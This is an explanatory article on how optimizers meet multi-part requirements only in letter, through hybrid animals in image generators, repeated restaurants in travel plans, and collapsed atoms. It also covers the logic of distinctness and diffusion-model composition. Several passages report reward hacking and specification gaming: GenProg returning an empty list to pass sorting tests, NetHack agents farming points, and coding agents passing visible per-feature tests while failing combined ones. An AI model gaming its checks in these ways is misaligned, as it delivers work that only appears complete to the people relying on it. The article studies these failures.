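# How optimizers meet multi-part requirements by merging, duplicating or overlapping the parts

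## What does it mean to meet a multi-part request in letter only?

Many requests to computer systems join several parts with "and," such as "draw a cat and a dog" or "write a database that supports both joining and grouping." Sometimes the result passes a check on every part even though the parts don't exist as separate, working things. The usual example comes from text-to-image models, which turn a written prompt into a picture. Given the prompt "a cat and a dog," such a model may draw one animal that has features of both.

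Suppose somebody checks this picture by asking separately whether it contains a cat and whether it contains a dog. Both answers are yes, because the only animal in the picture has a cat's ears and whiskers and a dog's muzzle and build.

A person would spot a hybrid animal at a glance, but an automatic check may well miss it. Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, gave 400 prompts of this kind, with pairs drawn from 17 animals, to Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open image model. Only 12.25% of the pictures showed both animals properly. Another 20.25% contained a hybrid, and in about half of those the hybrid was the only animal. The remaining 67.5% lacked one animal or both. The researchers sorted the pictures by running an object detector (a program that draws a box around each thing it recognises) once for each animal. On a cat-dog hybrid, the detector tends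 to return high-confidence boxes for both a cat and a dog around the same body. Because the hybrid would then be counted as one cat and one dog, the researchers classed a picture as a mixture if the two boxes overlapped by more than 90%.

Similarity scores, which rate how well a picture fits a text, do little better. One common method splits the prompt into "a cat" and "a penguin", scores the picture against each phrase, and keeps the lower score. Chen and colleagues show a pair of pictures for which this method scored a correct picture barely higher than one of a penguin next to a cat-penguin hybrid, 0.272 to 0.267. Scoring against the whole prompt put the hybrid picture ahead, 0.371 to 0.358. They chose this pair to illustrate the mistake, so it shows that the mistake can happen but not how often. The percentages come from one old model and can't be used to estimate the rates in current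 ones. The problem outlived that model, though. *Steer Away From Mode Collisions* (Dutta, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still opens with "a cat and a dog" as a common failure, in which one animal is missing, appears faintly or collides with the other.

### The basic terms

A *specification* is the written or coded statement of what a solution must satisfy, such as a prompt or a list of features for a program. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) separates the description of what a task should accomplish from the description of how to verify the result. The *checker* is the test, score or judge that decides whether a solution counts as satisfying the specification. The two descriptions occasionally coincide, as in the paper's example "solve x³ − x = 0", where substituting a candidate number into the equation is enough to check it. They differ for the prompt "a cat and a dog",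 because the person who types it has two animals in mind, while the checker contains only the questions somebody thought to include.

A *conjunctive specification* is one whose requirements, joined by "and", must all hold. The obvious way to check it is a *per-part check*, which tests each requirement alone and accepts the solution if all of them pass. The element of the solution that makes a requirement true is its *witness*. In a picture of a cat beside a dog, the cat is the witness for "there is a cat" and the dog is the witness for "there is a dog". In a picture of a single cat-dog hybrid, that one animal is the witness for both, which the logic of "and" allows. Anyone who wants two different witnesses must add a *distinctness constraint*, an explicit condition that they must not be the same thing.

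An *optimizer* is any process that searches for high-scoring solutions, such as neural network training, an evolutionary algorithm, a constraint solver, or a coding agent that rewrites a program until the tests pass. *Reward hacking* happens when an optimizer scores high on a checker but fails at what the checker was meant to measure.

The terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" are used somewhat differently across papers. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, treat them as the same thing, an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter definition of reward hacking, which requires that optimizing an imperfect stand-in make results worse by the true standard. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward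 hacking" for what models learn during training and studies specification gaming in models already in use.

On any of these definitions, a hybrid animal is a defective solution but not necessarily a case of reward hacking, which is only one of the ways an optimizer can arrive at it. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the hybrids came from the way Stable Diffusion handles the words and builds the picture. No checker steered the model towards them, and a per-part check simply doesn't detect them. Reward hacking requires that the score feed back into the search. Hong and colleagues set up that feedback by training an image model, Janus-Pro, against several automatic scores. With every score, they found duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines and blended bodies, including a human body with a bear's head.

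### Merging, duplication and overlap

*Merging* means using one element to meet two requirements that were meant to be met by separate elements. Suppose an office requires both an author and a reviewer to sign every report, and one person signs on both lines. The form is complete, but the report hasn't been reviewed, because the reviewer was supposed to be someone other than the author. Many pairs of requirements have no such purpose, and one thing can properly meet both.

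*Duplication* means copying one element into several places that were meant to hold different things. For example, a traveller asks for dinner on each of three nights and gets a plan with all three dinners at the same restaurant. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of test tasks for planning by language models, has a separate rule that restaurant choices should not repeat during a trip. It classes this rule as a "commonsense" constraint, one that a planner should respect without being told. Travellers rarely think to mention the rule, but a checker without it will pass the plan with the repeated restaurant.

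*Overlap* means that the required elements all exist but occupy the same space, time or resource. For example, two required meetings are both in the calendar, but they are booked for the same room at the same hour. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms, and it includes a purer case. An algorithm searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms put all the atoms on a single point. The arrangement included all the required atoms and had very low energy. This is also a *degenerate solution*, which satisfies the stated conditions only because the elements have collapsed into a trivial special case.

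Merging, duplication and overlap pass checks under different conditions. Merging works when one thing can pass two different tests, as a hybrid animal can. Duplication works when the tests are alike, as they are for "dinner on Monday" and "dinner on Tuesday". A model that draws two cats for "a cat and a dog", an error Chen and colleagues also describe, is caught because neither cat passes the test for a dog. Overlap works when every test looks at only one element and none checks what the elements share. No single extra question therefore catches all three. Counting the animals reveals a lone hybrid, but counting the dinners, meetings or atoms doesn't reveal a problem because the number is correct.

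### Parts that are missing and parts that do not connect

Two other failures are easy to confuse with these. One is omission, where the picture shows a cat and no dog. In image generation, omission has been much more common than blending. *Repairing Catastrophic-Neglect in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Attention-Guided Feature Enhancement* (2024) reports a manual inspection of pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Missing objects accounted for 93.4% of the faulty pictures for two-object prompts and 94.0% for three-object prompts, and the rest were blends. Hybrids make up a larger share of the faulty pictures in Chen and colleagues' data, about 23%. The two studies used different models and prompts, and Chen and colleagues counted a picture as a mixture even if one proper animal stood beside the hybrid.

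A missing part is easy to catch by asking a simple question, such as whether the picture contains a dog. Missing parts are the common fault, so someone who filters pictures with a reliable check for each part will throw out most of the bad ones. The bad pictures that survive will be mainly hybrids, which are rarer but pass the check for every part.

Giving a model the information it needs also reduces omission more than duplication. Xie and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo, now an old model, on travel planning in two settings. When the model had to look up flights, hotels and restaurants itself, 42 to 47% of its plans, depending on difficulty, left out key information. When the researchers gave it the flight and hotel information and a full list of restaurants, that fell to between 4 and 6%. The share of plans that repeated a restaurant fell much less, from 13–19% to 9–12%. The two settings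 are not strictly comparable on repeats, because some of the sparser plans may have avoided them simply by including fewer meals.

The other neighbouring failure, in which the parts all exist separately but do not work together, is harder to place. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build whole programs, including a database that answers queries in SQL, a language in which SELECT picks out data, JOIN combines tables and GROUP BY gathers rows into groups. The agents could see tests for each feature alone, but not the *held-out tests*, which combined the features in one query. Agents often wrote separate code for each feature. One database built this way passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. A query that joined employees to departments and then grouped the result by a column from the join failed because the grouping code could not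 find that column.

The database's JOIN and GROUP BY are real, separate features, so they would satisfy a distinctness constraint. The case still belongs in this discussion because it passes the same per-part check for the same reason: each requirement was tested alone, although the "and" in the request also required something of the parts together. The cat and the dog had to be two separate animals, and JOIN and GROUP BY had to be usable in one query.

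A hybrid needs more separation between its parts, but the database needs less. Zhao and colleagues trace the database's failure to the lack of a shared representation of columns and joined tables, which the separate pieces of code would all have to use. A *composition test*, which uses several required parts together, exposes this fault. Treating it as another case of merging, and asking the agent to keep its features further apart, would add to the separation that caused it.

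### Why no deceit is needed

The failure requires only a checker that accepts the collapsed solution and a search that reaches that solution more easily than the intended one. The literature often calls this cheating, but that term implies more than the failure requires.

GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty programs by evolution, shows that a request can be met in letter only without any intent to evade it. Lehman and colleagues describe how researchers gave it a sorting program with a bug, along with tests of whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. An evolutionary algorithm copies programs, varies them and keeps those that score well. It has no model of what the tests are for, so it cannot intend to evade them. It is more likely to find a change that cuts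 a sorting routine short than one that repairs it. Lehman and colleagues think that exploiting a loophole in a measure is often simpler than achieving the result the measure stands for.

The same holds for systems that learn. Dharna and colleagues describe agents trained to score points in the dungeon game NetHack. Many stayed on the early levels killing monsters and made no progress towards the game's goal. The researchers write that the agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable". Zhao and colleagues take the same view of the database, attributing its defects to optimizing one feature-level check at a time. They also found deliberate exploits elsewhere in their experiments, but these were rare.

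In travel planning, duplication can arise simply because the work is divided. *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) splits a trip among several planners that run in parallel, one for each day, and none has access to the reasoning behind the other days. Two planners may therefore choose the same restaurant, each for good reasons. The system keeps a shared register of venues already taken and rejects any repeat before it enters the plan. This is enough to prevent repeated venues, and it leaves each planner's reasoning about its own day unchanged.

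After the physicists changed their energy model so that carbon atoms could no longer share a point, the evolutionary search found new low-energy arrangements that broke a different law of physics.

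## Why does "a cat and a dog" not logically require two animals?

First-order logic is the standard formal language for statements about individual things and their properties. In this language, the request for a picture of a cat and a dog becomes:

∃x Cat(x) ∧ ∃y Dog(y)

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∧ means "and", so the formula reads "there is an x that is a cat, and there is a y that is a dog". The variables x and y may take the same value, so the formula is true of a picture with only one animal if that animal counts as both a cat and a dog.

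The same thing happens when people try to count in this notation. *Identity*, a set of teaching notes on logic, takes the sentence "At least two dogs have fleas". It is tempting to write that there is an x that is a dog with fleas and a y that is a dog with fleas. But that is logically equivalent to "at least one dog has fleas", because a single dog can be both x and y. The notes repair the formula by adding an inequality, and the same repair is available here:

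∃x ∃y (Cat(x) ∧ Dog(y) ∧ x ≠ y)

Both variables are now inside one pair of brackets because x ≠ y is a condition on the two together. Checking each part separately cannot enforce such a condition, because it never compares the two witnesses.

Wittgenstein proposed a different convention, in which different variables must take different values. Under this convention, as Wehmeier (2004) explains, ∃x∃y F(x, y) requires two things, and anyone who wants to allow one thing in both places must add "or ∃x F(x, x)". Hintikka showed that logic loses no expressive power under this convention. *Wittgenstein's Elimination of Identity for Quantifier-Free Logic* (Lampert and Säbel, 2021) describes a version of the rule that covers names as well as variables. If a writer forgets to specify whether two variables can refer to the same thing, the formula permits merging under the standard convention, while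 under Wittgenstein's it forbids sharing that may have been harmless.

### The fact that no cat is a dog

The formula leaves out the biological fact that no cat is a dog, or in symbols ∀x ¬(Cat(x) ∧ Dog(x)), where ∀ means "for every" and ¬ means "not". If x is a cat, y is a dog, and they are the same animal, then x is also a dog, which contradicts this fact. So x ≠ y follows without anybody writing it down, and people who type "a cat and a dog" are right to expect two animals.

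An automatic checker, however, uses a stand-in for Cat(x), such as "the detector reports a cat here with high confidence". Although no cat is a dog, Chen and colleagues' hybrids showed that a detector can report the same thing as both, so the proof that x and y differ no longer works.

Adding x ≠ y to this checker fixes only part of the problem. A picture of two cat-dog hybrids would pass, with one hybrid as x and the other as y. So would the picture of a penguin next to a cat-penguin hybrid, with the hybrid counted as the cat. A better request includes the background fact by asking for one animal that is a cat and not a dog, and another that is a dog and not a cat. This makes x ≠ y redundant and rejects hybrids whenever the detector reports both species on them. If the detector reports only "cat" on the cat-penguin hybrid, the penguin picture still passes.

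No such fact separates an author from a reviewer, so there somebody has to write the distinctness constraint down.

### Three roles and four people

Suppose a report needs an author, a reviewer and an approver, and four people work in the office. Each role can go to any of the four, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 assignments. If the three must be different people, there are only 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. In the other 40 assignments (62.5%), one person holds more than one role. That person has exactly two roles in 36 of them and all three in 4.

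Requiring that the author differ from the reviewer and the reviewer from the approver still lets the author approve their own report. With four people, this happens in 12 of the 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 assignments that meet both conditions. The Open Logic Project's *Identity*, a textbook chapter, gives the general rule that saying n things are all different requires an inequality for every pair. That takes n(n − 1)/2 inequalities, which is 3 for three roles and 45 for ten.

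With k roles and n people, there are nᵏ assignments, and n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1) of them give every role to a different person. The share in which somebody doubles up is therefore:

1 − n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1) / nᵏ

With three roles and 100 people, this is just under 3%. It rises as roles are added and reaches 100% once there are more roles than people.

These shares are not probabilities, because the optimizer doesn't choose assignments at random. An optimizer that has to involve as few people as possible will always pick an assignment in which one person holds all three roles, even though only 100 of the million assignments (0.01%) in the office of 100 are like that. An optimizer that spreads work evenly will pick one of the 24 assignments with three different people, even in the office of four. The count shows how much doubling up the wording allows, but how often it happens depends on what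 the optimizer is rewarded for and how it searches.

### Unique names

Writing an inequality for every pair is tedious, so databases usually assume by convention that individuals with different names are different individuals. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, lists this *unique name assumption* as one of three assumptions that a logical account of databases needs.

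An example in *Logic and Databases* (Gallaire, Minker and Nicolas, 1984) depends on Reiter's assumption that different names refer to different people. A database lists Jean and Paul as full professors, Andre as an associate professor and Pierre as an assistant professor, and somebody asks who is not a full professor. The expected answer is Pierre and Andre. But if "Pierre" might be another name for Jean, Pierre might be a full professor. The answer also relies on Reiter's other two assumptions, that nobody exists outside the database and that any claim the database doesn't support is false.

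The unique name assumption covers names, but the x and y in a request are variables, and two variables can take the same named value. *Equality*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, shows this with a rule for deciding whether a student has passed two courses. The rule requires the student to have passed a course C1 and a course C2, with C1 ≠ C2. In the example, Sam has passed English 101 and Physics 101. The search first uses English 101 for both C1 and C2. The inequality fails, so the search tries again and finds Physics 101. Without the inequality, the search would have stopped at its first answer, and a student who had passed only one course would have qualified. The unique name assumption establishes that English 101 and Physics 101 are different courses, but the rule needs the inequality to make use of that fact.

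The assumption is also false when two descriptions fit the same individual. *Equality* mentions Clark Kent and Superman, and a delivery person who comes at 8 a.m. and may also be the one who comes at 1 p.m. If a programmer enters "the author" and "the reviewer" as two names under this assumption, the system will rule out one person doing both jobs, even in an office that permits it.

### The all-different constraint

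In constraint programming, a user states conditions on some variables and a solver searches for values that meet them. Van Hoeve's *The alldifferent Constraint* defines the *all-different constraint* as the requirement that every variable in a list take a different value. For n variables, this single constraint replaces n(n − 1)/2 pairwise inequalities.

One of the survey's examples has six speakers, one conference room and six one-hour slots. Frédéric and Maarten can each speak only in slot 3 or 4. Krzysztof is free in slots 2 to 4, Jan-Georg in 2 to 5, Sebastian in 3 to 6, and Luca all day. A checker that tests only whether each speaker is free in their assigned slot accepts 1,152 timetables. Only two of those give everybody a separate slot. Frédéric and Maarten must take slots 3 and 4 in either order, which leaves slot 2 for Krzysztof, 5 for Jan-Georg, 6 for Sebastian and 1 for Luca.

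The speakers in this example are already different people, and the constraint requires their slots to differ, which prevents overlap. Listing the holders of three roles instead would prevent merging, and listing the restaurants for three dinners would prevent duplication. The constraint affects only what is listed, so six speakers in six separate slots could still all give the same speech.

Adding the constraint can also make a request impossible to satisfy. By Hall's theorem, which van Hoeve states for this constraint, a solution exists exactly when no group of variables outnumbers the values available to that group. If three variables can each be only 1 or 3, any two can differ but all three cannot. The same would happen in the office if only two of the four people were qualified for any of the three roles, and checking the roles two at a time would not reveal the problem.

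### No confusion

An algebraic specification describes a type of data by listing its constants, its operations and the equations they must obey. Truth values, for instance, need two constants, true and false, and an operation "not", with the equations not(true) = false and not(false) = true. A programmer could satisfy both equations with a type that has only one value, called both "true" and "false". This degenerate solution works for every specification that consists only of equations, because both sides of each equation always equal that one value.

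The *no confusion* condition excludes the case where true equals false. Meseguer and Goguen, in *Initiality, induction, and computability*, take the condition from earlier work by Burstall and Goguen. Under it, two items are the same if and only if the equations prove them equal. The two equations for "not" don't prove that true equals false, since both also hold when the two values are different. A companion condition, *no junk*, excludes anything that the listed constants and operations cannot produce, such as a third truth value, "maybe". Together the two conditions determine the data type, apart from the labels on its items. Bergstra and Heering describe this as a common way to interpret algebraic specifications.

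The "no confusion" condition is more flexible than the unique name assumption, under which "2 + 2" and "4" would have to name different numbers. No confusion allows them to name the same number because the equations of arithmetic prove them equal. But the condition still depends on the author stating every intended equality. If no equation links Clark Kent to Superman, for example, they count as two people.

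### Separating conjunction

Merging also occurs in programs, where two variables may hold the address of the same memory cell, so that a change made through one also affects the other. Reynolds's *Separation Logic* begins with a short program that reverses a list by redirecting its links. The program malfunctions if the list it is building shares cells with the list it is taking apart. To rule this out in ordinary logic, the programmer must add a condition that no cell is reachable from both lists. If a third list must stay untouched, the programmer must add more conditions comparing it with the other two.

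Reynolds and his colleagues instead built the condition into a new kind of "and". The *separating conjunction* P ∗ Q is true if the memory can be split into two parts with no cell in common, where P holds in one and Q in the other. O'Hearn, who developed the logic with Reynolds and others, pronounces the star "and separately" in a later review, also titled *Separation Logic*.

Suppose a memory has two cells, at addresses 10 and 42, and each contains the number 1. The formula x ↪ 1 means "the cell at address x contains 1, whatever else is in memory". If x is 10 and y is 42, both x ↪ 1 ∧ y ↪ 1 and x ↪ 1 ∗ y ↪ 1 are true. The starred version is true because the memory can be split into two parts with one cell in each. If x and y are both 10, the version with the ordinary "and" (∧) is still true, because cell 10 satisfies both halves. The starred version is false, because both parts would need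 cell 10 and only one of them can contain it.

Reynolds also has a stricter arrow. The formula x ↦ 1 is true only if the memory consists of exactly one cell, at address x, containing 1. The results for the same two-cell memory are:

| Formula | x = 10, y = 42 | x = 10, y = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| x ↪ 1 ∧ y ↪ 1 | true | true |
| x ↪ 1 ∗ y ↪ 1 | true | false |
| x ↦ 1 ∧ y ↦ 1 | false | false |
| x ↦ 1 ∗ y ↦ 1 | true | false |

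The third formula is false in both columns because each half requires the whole memory to be a single cell. It can be true only in a one-cell memory where x and y are the same address, so with the strict arrow, ordinary "and" forces the two to merge.

Ordinary and separating conjunction also differ when the same statement appears twice. In ordinary logic, P ∧ P is equivalent to P, so one cell can satisfy the same claim any number of times. But x ↦ 1 ∗ x ↦ 1 is always false, because it would require two cells at the same address.

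The star separates only memory. Reynolds shows that it behaves just like ordinary "and" for statements that don't depend on what is in memory, such as "3 is less than 5". It also doesn't compare what the cells contain. O'Hearn's review uses it to specify a procedure that copies a tree, after which two separate structures in memory represent the same tree. The contents should be identical in that case, because the programmer wants a copy that can be changed without affecting the other. But the traveller wanted three different dinners, and three separate records that all contain the same restaurant would still satisfy the star.

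A similar rule for pictures would require the cat and the dog to occupy separate regions. If the tests for "cat" and "dog" each required a whole animal, a lone hybrid would fail. But if a cat's ears were enough for one test and a dog's muzzle for the other, a hybrid with both could pass, because the ears and muzzle occupy separate regions of its head.

### Separate things that are too alike

The plain inequality x ≠ y is easy to satisfy. *Equality* distinguishes being equal from being similar, and gives the example of two chairs that are identical in all respects. They are still two chairs, so the inequality holds. It also holds for two dinners at the same restaurant and for two carbon atoms at the same point.

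To exclude such cases, the specification must compare a property of the things, as in restaurant(x) ≠ restaurant(y) or position(x) ≠ position(y). These conditions are stronger than x ≠ y. If x and y were the same thing, they would have the same restaurant or position, so a difference in either implies x ≠ y, but two different things can still share a restaurant or position.

Even requiring the parts to differ in some property can be too weak when that property varies continuously. Two atoms a billionth of a nanometre apart have different positions, but for any chemical purpose they are in the same place. The specification therefore needs a minimum distance. Logic alone can't determine that distance, so for carbon atoms it has to come from physics.

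## Why do image generators blend two objects into one?

Stable Diffusion and many other image generators are *diffusion models*. Developers add random noise to pictures and train a neural network to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each of a few dozen steps. The noise estimate at each step also gives the *score*, written ∇ log p(x), where x is the unfinished picture, treated as a list of numbers, and p(x) is its probability under the model. The score is the direction in which a small change to x raises that probability fastest. A prompt changes the probabilities, so with "a cat" the score points towards pictures of cats.

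### Adding the scores of separate models

An image generator can draw two objects by adding the scores of two models, one for each object, at every step. A score is the gradient of a log probability, so the sum is the score of the product p₁(x)p₂(x). The product seems like a natural way to express "and", because a picture is probable under it only if it is probable under both models.

Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues explain in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025) why the product of two models cannot yield two objects when each model has only seen pictures of one. Suppose one model learned from pictures with a single object in the lower left corner, and the other from pictures with a single object in the upper right. Each model has in effect learned that the rest of the picture is empty, so a picture with both objects has zero probability under either model, and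 therefore under the product.

A small example makes the arithmetic visible. Let a picture consist of two numbers, which measure how much of object one and object two is present. A value of 0 means that the object is absent, and 3 means that it is complete. Let every distribution be a bell curve with variance 1 in both coordinates, written N(centre, I):

- the empty background, p_b = N((0, 0), I)
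- object one alone, p₁ = N((3, 0), I)
- object two alone, p₂ = N((0, 3), I)

The score of such a curve at a point is the centre minus the point. At (x, y), the score of p₁ is (3 − x, −y) and the score of p₂ is (−x, 3 − y). They add up to (3 − 2x, 3 − 2y), which is zero at (1.5, 1.5). The product is therefore centred there, on a picture of two half-formed objects. The complete pair at (3, 3) is possible, because bell curves never quite reach zero, but its density is about 90 times lower than at the centre. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, in which the centre of a product of bell curves is an average of their centres, with narrower curves weighted more heavily. Since each centre here is a picture that lacks one of the objects, their average can't show both objects complete.

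Subtracting the background's score once fixes this and gives the score of p₁p₂/p_b. The background's score is (−x, −y), so the total becomes (3 − x, 3 − y), which is zero at (3, 3), where both objects are complete. This works because p₁ and the empty background have the same score in the second coordinate. The subtraction cancels p₁'s pull towards "no object two" and leaves only p₂'s score in that coordinate.

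Bradley and colleagues prove that this works whenever each object alters its own region of the picture. They assume that each model matches the background outside its region, that the contents of the region are independent of the rest, and that the background's regions are independent of one another. An ordinary diffusion sampler then produces what they call a *projective composition*, in which region one has the same distribution as under the first model and region two has the same distribution as under the second. Neither model needs to have been trained on a picture with both objects.

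If two objects alter the same coordinate, their changes add up. For example, with p₁ at (3, 0) and p₂ at (−3, 0), the corrected formula is centred at (0, 0), which is an empty scene.

The researchers tested the theory on CLEVR, which consists of computer-rendered scenes of simple solid shapes, by trying to compose up to nine objects at chosen locations. In experiment A, each model had learned a single object at one location, and the background was empty. The method placed several objects correctly but got worse as the number grew. Objects cast shadows on one another and can overlap in view, so the regions were only roughly independent.

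Experiment B used the same single-object models, but its background was the distribution of all the training pictures, each with one object at a random location. This is the usual choice in earlier work, and it follows from the rules of conditional probability if the objects can appear together in some overall distribution. No such distribution existed here, because no training picture had two objects. The composition failed entirely, and attempts to compose many objects often produced no objects.

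The two-coordinate example suggests why. If an even mixture of p₁ and p₂ replaces the empty background, the peak moves back to (1.5, 1.5). With nine objects, nine coordinates and the corresponding mixture, the peak is at 1/3 in every coordinate. Each object is then only a ninth complete, so the scene is nearly empty.

In experiment C, the training scenes were crowded. Each model learned from scenes with an object at one particular location and up to four others at random places, and the background had one to five random objects. The usual choice of background worked, and the method could compose more than five objects, the most in any training scene, although flaws appeared at large numbers. In a crowded scene, one object's location is a poor guide to the others, so the condition roughly holds again. Bradley and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why the usual method often succeeds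 with text-to-image models, which learn from pictures full of different things.

The "region" can also be a set of features instead of pixels. The researchers use this to explain how content and style can combine successfully, as with a particular dog in an oil painting. With features, however, the sampler can fail to produce a correct composition even when one exists. In another CLEVR experiment, yellow objects combined successfully with blue, cyan and magenta ones but not with red, green, brown or grey ones.

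This method works poorly for two animals because both prompts determine the picture's subject. When Bradley and colleagues added the scores for "photo of a dog" and "photo of a horse" in SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, the combination failed, but "photo of a dog" and "photo, with red hat" worked. Dutta and colleagues found that, on prompts for two animals, plain SDXL got 0.70 on BLIP-VQA, in which a second model answers questions about whether the picture matches the prompt. Adding the scores of the separate phrases lowered this to 0.28, and the pictures had missing or merged objects.

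Some researchers avoid adding models' predictions together across the whole picture. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Factor-Wise Expert Composition in Discrete Diffusion Models*, worked on puzzles made of coloured grids, using one model that had learned where objects are and another that had learned their colours. The first model's colour predictions are arbitrary, but giving each model a single weight lets them affect every cell. Their method uses the more confident model's prediction in each cell, and it consistently did better than methods with one weight per model.

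All of this concerns systems that combine several scores. An ordinary generator uses one score for a whole prompt such as "a cat and a dog", a case that Bradley and colleagues explicitly exclude. Their theory shows how combining models can produce half-formed objects, but it doesn't establish that the same thing happens inside a single model.

### Pictures dominated by one concept

Dutta and colleagues offer a rival hypothesis that does apply to a single model. A *mode* of a distribution is a local peak, such as a picture that is more probable than any slightly altered version. They suggest that some modes for the whole prompt overlap with the modes for one of its concepts. For example, a few training photographs of cats may have a small dog in the background. The model may give such a picture a high probability under "a cat and a dog", so sampling drifts toward a large cat with a barely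 visible dog. They attribute this to unstable training and the relative scarcity of prompts with several concepts, and illustrate the hypothesis with a two-dimensional toy example.

Their remedy, called CO3, steers the picture towards high values of

p(x | C) / ∏ p(x | cᵢ)

where C is the whole prompt, the cᵢ are its separate concepts and ∏ means "multiply over all of them". In terms of scores, the method starts from the score for "a cat and a dog" and subtracts the scores for "a cat" and "a dog". The signs are the opposite of those in score composition, because the score for the whole prompt is supposed to include both animals already.

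Suppose that, in the earlier bell-curve example, the whole prompt makes three results equally probable: the complete pair at (3, 3), the half-formed pair at (1.5, 1.5), and object one alone at (3, 0). The product p₁p₂ is 90 times higher at the half-formed pair than at the complete pair, so dividing by it strongly favours the complete pair over the half-formed one. But p₁p₂ is the same at (3, 3) and (3, 0), so dividing by it doesn't favour the complete pair over object one alone. Dividing by p₁ alone would, by a factor of 90. CO3 moves in that direction by giving a larger negative weight to whichever concept the current noise estimate most resembles.

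Dutta and colleagues tested CO3 on SDXL with 50 steps, applying it during the first ten. They scored the pictures with BLIP-VQA and with ImageReward, an automatic score trained on human preferences:

| Prompt type | ImageReward, SDXL | ImageReward, with CO3 | BLIP-VQA, SDXL | BLIP-VQA, with CO3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two animals | 0.78 | 1.23 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Animal and object | 1.56 | 1.67 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
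| Two coloured objects | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

On coloured objects, a competing method called ToMe scored higher than CO3 on BLIP-VQA, at 0.64. Eleven human raters preferred CO3 to plain SDXL on complex everyday prompts, giving them average ratings of 0.80 and 0.60. On the complex prompts in a separate set about rare concepts, they rated plain SDXL slightly higher, at 0.63 to 0.61.

These gains are better evidence that CO3 works than that the researchers' hypothesis is correct, although the researchers take them as support for it. During the first three steps, CO3 replaces the starting noise instead of correcting the picture, and this alone raised ImageReward on animal pairs from 0.78 to 1.09. A better starting point could help whether or not modes overlap. The scores also don't distinguish pictures with hybrids from pictures with a missing animal, and the hypothesis is mainly about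 missing animals.

### Two words attached to the same region

The most detailed explanation of hybrids is that the model links the words for two objects to the same area of the picture. The network divides the unfinished picture into patches. *Cross-attention* connects words to patches, so each word has a map of how strongly it influences each patch. *Self-attention* connects patches to each other, which lets the fur on one part of an animal match the fur on the rest. If the maps for "cat" and "dog" are both strong in the same area, the model may draw features of both animals there.

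Attend-and-Excite, which Chefer and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt to correct these maps. Qiu, Wang and Tang (2024), in *Self-Cross Diffusion Guidance for Text-to-Image Synthesis of Similar Subjects*, describe how it works. For each object word k, with attention map A_k, the method takes the value at the strongest patch. It then computes

max over k of (1 − max A_k)

which is large if any word lacks a strong patch. The method adjusts the unfinished picture to reduce this number, which strengthens the most neglected word.

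Attend-and-Excite checks each object separately inside the generator, so the strongest patches for "cat" and "dog" can lie on the same head. The method therefore helps more with missing objects than with hybrids. *AI-T2I* (Cao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows an image in which a cat still blends with a turtle after Attend-and-Excite is applied.

Qiu and colleagues added a penalty for overlap. For the prompt "a bear and an elephant", their method, Self-Cross, selects all the patches where attention to the word "bear" is strong and combines their self-attention maps to show which parts of the picture influence the bear's appearance. At every patch, it takes the smaller of the values in this map and the map for "elephant", then adds these up over the picture. It does the same with the animals swapped. The total is zero only if no patch is active in both maps being compared, so reducing it pushes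 the animals apart. When the researchers used only the bear's single strongest patch, the animals still mixed. With 16 patches, some mixing remained in details such as hair, teeth and feet.

They then had GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that can examine pictures, answer true-or-false questions about the results. One asked whether both subjects were present and another whether the picture was free of mixing. They compared Self-Cross with InitNO, which uses attention maps to choose better starting noise, and CONFORM, which pulls related words' maps together and pushes the others apart. Selected results from Qiu and colleagues are:

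| Model and prompts | Method | All subjects present | No mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, two animals | none | 40% | 72% |
| | InitNO | 89% | 82% |
| | Self-Cross | 95% | 93% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, two similar subjects | none | 53% | 85% |
| | InitNO | 69% | 74% |
| | Self-Cross | 77% | 77% |
| | CONFORM with Self-Cross | 81% | 93% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, three similar subjects | none | 34% | 70% |
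| | Self-Cross | 58% | 77% |

On version 2.1, InitNO made both subjects appear more often but also made mixing more common. Qiu and colleagues note that the plain model usually draws only one of the two, so there is nothing to mix. A fix for missing objects can therefore produce hybrids in some images that would otherwise have lacked an object, and a model that leaves objects out can score misleadingly well on "no mixing".

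The results on version 1.4 are fairly good evidence that overlap causes hybrids, because the researchers intervened on the overlap and mixing fell, but the link is not exact. *Performance Plateaus in Inference-Time Scaling for Text-to-Image Diffusion Without External Models* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2025) retested these methods with ten random seeds and a score that combined presence, recognisability and absence of mixing. On animal pairs, plain Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 53%, and the methods raised this to between 79% and 86% after ten calculations of their attention penalties. Using 300 calculations to find noise with a lower penalty brought the best method only to 88%. If low overlap guaranteed a good picture, the extra search should have helped more. The ranking also changed with the model. On version 2.1, CONFORM reached 88% and Self-Cross only 78%.

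Newer models use a different network design, the transformer, in which words and image patches often pass through the same attention layers. *Towards Transformer-Based Aligned Generation with Self-Coherence Guidance* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier remedies had limited effect when applied directly to transformers.

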